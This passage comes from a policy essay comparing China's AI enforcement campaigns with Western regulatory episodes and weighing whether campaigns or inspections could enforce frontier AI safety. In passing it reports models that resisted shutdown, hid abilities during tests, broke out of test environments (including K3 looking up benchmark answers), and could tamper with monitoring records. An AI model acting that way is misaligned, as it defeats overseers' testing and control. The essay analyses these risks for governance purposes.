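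The order had one target and no schedule, and it did not mobilize other officials, so it was not a campaign. It more closely resembles China's treatment of Ant in 2020. In both cases the government stopped a major product without accusing the company of breaking a law, gave few reasons, and let the company resume or restructure after it had made commitments. The order also came ten days after the president had ruled out licensing, so companies had no more warning than Ant did. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that it was unclear why the government had singled out Anthropic, and that some people suspected a connection with the company's dispute with the Pentagon. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the Pentagon had labeled the company a supply-chain risk after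 it refused to let the military use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare.

Still, others could respond in ways they could not in Ant's case. Anthropic publicly criticized the order the same evening, and Bloomberg published the letter four days later. On June 23 the company Legion Legaltech sued the government over the order. In July a House committee questioned Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, who confirmed that no other agencies had reviewed the decision and said the law did not require such a review (S&P Global (2026)). Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon's decision in a federal appeals court, and its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) gives May 19 as the date for oral argument.

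None of this produced clear rules. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argued in August that the order had in effect turned a voluntary system for testing new models into a licensing system. In October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that the government had still not published the framework for that system, and that it was unclear which models the system covered.

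### How the episodes compare with Chinese campaigns

| | Chinese campaigns and crackdown | Operation AI Comply | ChatGPT in Italy | Grok investigations | Order against Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who gives the order | Central leadership or a national agency | Commissioners, by vote | The data protection authority | Each regulator separately | Commerce Secretary |
| Targets | From one platform to thousands of apps | Five businesses | One company | One company | One company |
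| Time to sanction | Days for app removals, 107 days for Alibaba's fine, nearly 13 months for Didi's | Start of investigations not announced | 10 days from breach to ban, 19 months from ban to fine | 7 days from Ofcom's first contact to a formal case; an earlier EU case against X took 2 years | 3 days from release to order |
| Reasons published | Mostly totals and short notices; a full decision for Alibaba | Complaints, settlements and dissents | Full list of charges in the decision | Suspected violations | None at first; the press published the letter |
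| Access to courts | Exists on paper, but the largest companies have not used it | Judges approved three of the five restrictions | Court annulled the fine | Ofcom needs a court to block a site | Another company sued; controls ended a week later |
| Who answers for failure | Officials, to their superiors | Commissioners, through public votes and a change of government | The authority, in court | Each regulator for its own case | An official, before Congress |

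The campaigns differ most in their number of targets. The FTC sued five businesses, while the first phase of China's 2026 AI campaign dealt with over 14,000 products. The figures aren't directly comparable, because an American lawsuit can end a business, while most of the Chinese products probably needed only a correction. But a handful of lawsuits can't deter many companies. Suppose 1,000 companies each earn $100,000 a year from false claims about AI, and the FTC sues five of them. Each has a 0.5% chance of getting caught, so the penalty would have to exceed $20 million to make the false claims unprofitable, whereas DoNotPay paid $193,000. Bad publicity and lawsuits by customers also deter companies, but they would have to make up for the very large difference between those amounts.

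Western regulators can also act within days, as the Garante, Ofcom and the Commerce Department did. Penalties take years in Europe because companies can contest each step and regulators have to settle which of them is responsible. This delay has a drawback for the public, which by March 2026 still had no final European decision on whether OpenAI's use of personal data was legal. SAMR needed less than four months to fine Alibaba, although it might have needed much longer if Alibaba had contested the case.

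Priorities also change in both systems. American priorities changed after the 2024 election, and Chinese priorities changed in 2022, when the economy weakened. Companies at least know when elections will happen, but the order against Anthropic shows that an American government can also change direction between them.

Chinese and Western officials also answer for different mistakes. In China, superiors mostly punish officials for doing too little, as they did with thousands during the environmental inspections, though they have recently begun to punish abusive enforcement too. The Western regulators in these episodes mainly had to defend themselves for going too far. The Garante lost in court, and a congressional committee questioned Kessler. Western officials who ignore a problem for years face no comparable pressure, so the Chinese system may be stricter in this respect.

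### Differences of kind and of degree

Van Rooij is right that much of what defines a campaign also exists in the West. Chinese and Western regulators both choose targets after scandals, follow political priorities, announce cases together for publicity, and sometimes restrict a company before proving anything. They differ in degree on these practices and on openness. The Commerce Department explained less about its order against Anthropic than SAMR did about its fine on Alibaba.

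Mobilization is closer to a difference in kind. In China, the center can make thousands of officials across many agencies and provinces work on one problem and make their careers depend on the results. None of the four Western episodes involved anything similar. The White House told the FTC to review its old orders, which shows that an American president can also direct a nominally independent agency. But the White House used this power to cancel an order, and it had no network of local officials to carry out a campaign.

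Perry (2024) also describes how Chinese Communist rule blurs the lines between formal and informal governance and between legal and illegal methods. American AI policy has begun to blur some of the same lines. A company that has just lost access to its customers for more than two weeks will find it hard to refuse a nominally voluntary test.

The clearest difference in kind is that Western courts can overrule regulators, and large companies are willing to sue. OpenAI challenged the Garante's 15 million euro fine in court and won. Didi faced a far larger fine and, as far as is known, never sued. But court cases take time, and the order against Anthropic ended after 18 days. If a government can get what it wants from a company in less than three weeks, the right to sue may matter little in practice, even where courts are independent.

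## Whether campaigns could enforce frontier AI safety rules

China's AI campaigns have so far enforced rules on content, labels and registration. Rules for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, would address other dangers, such as a model that can break into computer systems or that resists shutdown. A campaign notice can't lawfully create new offenses, so what a campaign could do about these dangers depends first on developers' existing duties.

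### What binds developers at the end of 2026

China still has no general AI law. On November 3, 2026, an official at the state planning agency promised to speed up work on one and to write safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, Caixin reported.

The binding duties are mostly the ones the 2026 campaign enforced: filing or registration, safety assessments, content filtering and labels. *AI Policy in China*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, says the assessments largely followed a technical document from TC260, a standards committee under the CAC. Contributors to the national security site Lawfare call China's AI regulation strict but say it mainly protects the Communist Party's control of information. *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, a newsletter from the Beijing-based AI safety organization Concordia AI, says newer rules cover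 ethics reviews and AI companions, and ban virtual partner services for minors.

The biggest gap is models that companies use only internally, because the rules on generative AI cover only services offered to the public. A company could train a dangerous model and use it in its own research for months without filing anything under those rules.

The AI clause in the amended Cybersecurity Law added no new legal requirements, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*. The newsletter also describes new guidelines for AI emergencies, which set up procedures for responding to an incident but mention frontier risks only briefly.

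By late October 2026 China also had new export controls on AI. In July, officials had talked with Chinese companies about export restrictions or licenses for advanced models, according to RANE's *Beijing Explores Potential Export Restrictions on Advanced AI Models* (2026). The talks may have covered open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. A contributor to DigiChina's *Forum* on that month's World AI Conference found it unclear whether officials were worried about safety or about losing technology to foreigners. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* described the eventual controls as "not the end of open weight". Export controls might keep a dangerous model from foreigners, but they wouldn't make it safer to use in China.

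Chinese officials have addressed frontier risks most directly in TC260's safety framework. Version 2.0 sorted AI risks into five levels, from low to "extremely serious", according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. Carnegie Endowment (2025) described this version as non-binding but a possible preview of future standards and regulations.

TC260 published the successor framework, *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, on September 14, 2026. It mentions models that refused to shut down, hid their abilities when they noticed a test, or broke out of a test environment into real outside systems. It also says self-improving AI could escape human control. But TC260 still calls innovation and development the top priority.

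The framework could matter in a campaign even though it isn't law. In a state television interview reposted in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the legal scholar Wen Yuheng called it a yardstick that regulators can use to judge companies. Officials could therefore ask a company in a regulatory interview why it had ignored the framework, and few companies would defend themselves by saying it was optional.

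Companies have also made voluntary promises. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* reported corporate safety commitments in early 2025 and the launch of the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of leading institutions. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, is skeptical of the commercial developers and puts the chance that DeepSeek privately runs state-of-the-art tests for dangerous abilities at less than one in five. This estimate is one writer's guess, and outsiders have little evidence to check it against.

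### Which duties inspectors could check

Suppose that China made some of these promises binding. A campaign could check some of the new duties much more easily than others:

| Possible duty | What an inspector needs | What a short campaign could establish |
|---|---|---|
| File the model | The public list of filings | Whether the company has filed |
| Label AI-generated material | A sample of the output | Whether labels are there that day |
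| Withdraw a product | Access to app stores and websites | Whether the company still offers it |
| Test for dangerous abilities | The model, computing power and specialists | Whether a test report exists, and little about its quality |
| Protect the weights from theft | Access to servers, logs and staff | Whether security was good during the visit |
| Report incidents | Internal records, or employees who will talk | How many reports arrived, but not how many should have |
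| Control internal use | Continuous records of what the model does | Very little |

Officials can count the results for the first three duties, and Chinese regulators already put much of their effort into those duties. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) attributes this year's tougher enforcement to the labeling requirements and new rules for particular sectors.

Tests for dangerous abilities are harder to judge. A company can produce a report by any deadline, but the result depends on how hard the testers tried to get the model to do something dangerous. If the model hides an ability during tests, as TC260 says some do, the report will look the same as one on a harmless model. The company may also have a new version a few weeks later that would need another test.

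A campaign could discourage companies from reporting incidents. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* explains that American and European rules set deadlines for these reports, such as 72 hours under New York's RAISE Act. In a hypothetical case, a company believes that if it hides an incident, there is a 10% chance that officials will discover it and fine the company 10 million yuan. The expected cost of hiding the incident is therefore 1 million yuan. If reporting it would normally cost 200,000 yuan, the company will report it. But if officials in a campaign are looking for companies to punish, and reporting would cost 2 million yuan, the company will hide the incident unless the chance of discovery rises above 20%.

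Protection for employees who report problems would raise that chance, and most of the frameworks CSIS compared include it. Without this protection, the number of reported incidents could fall during a campaign, and officials could present the fall as progress.

### The case for a campaign

The small number of developers is the best argument for a campaign. *Red Lines* (2026), an American report on national security risks, counts at least seven Chinese developers of highly capable open-weight systems. Beijing could deal with seven companies directly, as it does with the big platforms. But Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* stresses the wide range of companies and institutions that make such models in China. Many others can also modify a model once it is public.

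The state also has a lot of power over these companies, since it can withhold a filing or have their apps removed from stores within days.

A campaign might also help with what Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* calls the "expertise-authority gap". In both China and the United States, the people who know how to test frontier models mostly lack the power to act on the results, and the agencies with that power lack the expertise. In China, the CAC, the MIIT, the science ministry and the security agencies all have some responsibility, but none has a clear mandate to evaluate frontier risks. Campaigns are good at getting agencies to cooperate, so a leading group could put the testers and the officials on the same team for a few months.

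But it couldn't train new testers in that time. China has begun to build this capacity. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) describes a state-led effort whose concerns include data leaks and false answers. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes tests in which a major state-affiliated think tank found that most coding models lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Some of the expertise a campaign would need therefore exists, at least for cyberattacks.

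### Why a campaign would probably come late

Chinese leaders want AI to grow and have encouraged open releases. In July 2026, Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source", according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026). In the same speech, he also called for AI to remain secure and controllable. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, concludes that Beijing wants both openness and control and has not yet decided how to balance them. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* suggests that Beijing may settle on different rules for different levels of risk.

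Until the leadership decides to act, regulators have little reason to stop a successful company. In 2024 Zhang predicted in The Wire China that regulators were highly unlikely to take very aggressive action against any large AI company. The prediction has mostly held up, as penalties for developers have been mild. Zhang also warned in The Strategist that a lax approach to AI could lead to a regulatory crisis later.

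The contributors to Lawfare expect that people will use very capable open models for all sorts of hacking, that some of it will embarrass the party, and that regulators will then rein in releases. This is plausible, and it fits Zhou's theory that crises trigger campaigns. But a campaign prompted by an attack would start after the model that made the attack possible had been released. With most products, officials who acted late could still order a recall. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight AI, points out that nobody can recall a released model, and that users can get around its safeguards by training it further.

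Officials also have an incentive to report good results. *Local Detours on a Narrow Path*, an essay about how AI treaties could fail, imagines labs and local officials gradually persuading Chinese regulators to accept an underreported training run or a rigged test. The scenario is speculative, but officials in a campaign have to show results by a fixed date, and it is better for them to report that every developer passed than to say they aren't sure how to do the testing.

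### A hypothetical incident

Suppose a Chinese company releases an open-weight model, and people download a million copies, 600,000 of them in China. Two months later, researchers discover that the model can break into the control systems of water utilities with little human help. Nobody has used it for an attack yet. Such an ability is plausible. RANE described GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, as almost as good as Anthropic's Mythos at finding software vulnerabilities.

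In the first week, a campaign could achieve a good deal:

- The CAC summons the developer, which shuts down its own chatbot and stops selling access to the model.
- Chinese download sites remove the weights, and cloud companies stop running the model for customers.
- Officials use the registration list to find apps built on the model, and app stores remove them.
- Security agencies warn the water utilities, which disconnect vulnerable equipment and begin repairs.
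- Other developers have to test their own models for the same ability before releasing anything new.

Chinese agencies have already responded to one fast-spreading AI agent, OpenClaw, with warnings and advice, a milder approach than a campaign. The Ministry of State Security published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", named after the slang for running the agent, and posts about the manual got more than a million views on one social network. The national cybersecurity emergency center issued warnings and later gave separate advice to ordinary users, companies, cloud providers and developers, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*.

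A campaign couldn't get the copies back. If Chinese users deleted 95% of theirs, officials could report 570,000 deletions, but 30,000 copies would remain in China and 400,000 abroad. Most of the people who wanted to misuse the model would also keep it. Anyone with even one surviving copy could make more, perhaps under a different name.

The developer couldn't repair those copies either. TC260 acknowledges in its framework that people can remove an open model's safeguards and that developers can't update every copy. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* makes the same point about GLM-5.2.

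The size of the model would help officials somewhat. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte per parameter, it takes up 1.4 terabytes, far more than an ordinary computer can hold in memory. Most people would have to rent computers to run it, and cloud companies can refuse to rent to them. But Beijing can give orders only to Chinese cloud companies, and somebody could use the model's answers to train a smaller one that runs on cheaper equipment.

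The warning to the water utilities would probably be the most useful step in that week, because it works even against people who keep the model. An agency could issue it without a campaign if it learned of the danger early and had the authority to tell others.

### Moonshot's cut

A developer can also reduce a dangerous ability before it releases the weights. Moonshot did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to K3, in October 2026. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company removed material related to cyberattacks from the model's training. Moonshot said it did not want to push the limits of what freely available models can do.

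Moonshot measured the effect with its own test, in which models try to exploit real software flaws. A version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released model solved 81%, so the failure rate doubled from 9.5% to 19%. But the previous model, K3, had solved only 33.3%, so the released model still solved about 2.4 times as many. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, called the company's account frank and unusual for a model launch, but noted that nobody outside Moonshot could check its figures until the weights came out.

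No known Chinese rule required the cut. Regulation may still have influenced it indirectly, because officials had been discussing export limits with AI companies since July. Moonshot also announced the new model less than six weeks after TC260 warned in its framework that AI was making cyberattacks easier.

Moonshot had other reasons to be careful. In July the White House accused it of using banned Nvidia chips. In August K3 drew scrutiny for escaping from a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online.

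The behavior of other developers is mixed evidence. By Moonshot's count, DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash solved 85.7% of the tasks, more than the released Kimi model, which suggests that regulators had not imposed a common limit. But Concordia AI reported in September that Z.ai had released GLM-5.3 in stages, so Moonshot was not the only Chinese developer to try a more cautious release. Regulation probably contributed at most a general expectation that companies be careful, and Moonshot chose the method and size of the cut itself.

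A campaign would have trouble enforcing this kind of cut to training data across the industry. Inspectors would need the training data to check the cut and a version of the model trained without the cut to measure its effect, and only the developer has these. They could instead set a maximum score on a shared test, which is easier to check, but developers would then have a reason to train their models to do badly on that particular test.

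### Scheduled inspections as a middle course

China could also send technical inspectors to each developer on a regular schedule, as it does with its environmental inspections. Visiting seven developers every quarter, for two weeks each time, would take one team 56 weeks a year. Two teams would therefore be enough, provided that they had the right specialists and computing power.

How much the visits achieve depends on how often they happen. Suppose a model develops a dangerous ability at a random moment and the company releases the weights two months later. The chance that inspectors arrive before the release is 2/12, or about 17%, with one inspection a year, and 2/3, or about 67%, with quarterly inspections. This assumes that inspectors always recognize the ability and that the company doesn't arrange its releases around their visits.

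A required test before every open release would close that loophole, because inspectors would come whenever a company wanted to publish weights. A two-week delay would also be fairly small compared with K3's lag behind the leading American models, which a joint American and British evaluation cited in Lawfare put at about six months. Companies would probably prefer this delay to a sudden ban on open releases after an attack.

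Regular visits would still be necessary for models that a company uses only internally. With quarterly visits, such a model could have a dangerous ability for six weeks on average before inspectors could find it. Continuous records of what the model does would help between visits, as smokestack sensors do at power plants, but inspectors would have to make sure that neither the company nor the model itself could alter the records.

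The pollution evidence is a reason for caution, because coal plants returned to their earlier practices after a single inspection, and it is uncertain how much repeated inspections help. Inspectors of AI companies would also need legal authority to access unreleased models and block their release, which the promised AI law could give them. TC260's framework calls for regulatory "sandboxes", supervised trials in which companies may make and correct mistakes. If companies could report a dangerous test result in a sandbox without an automatic penalty, they would have less reason to hide it from inspectors.
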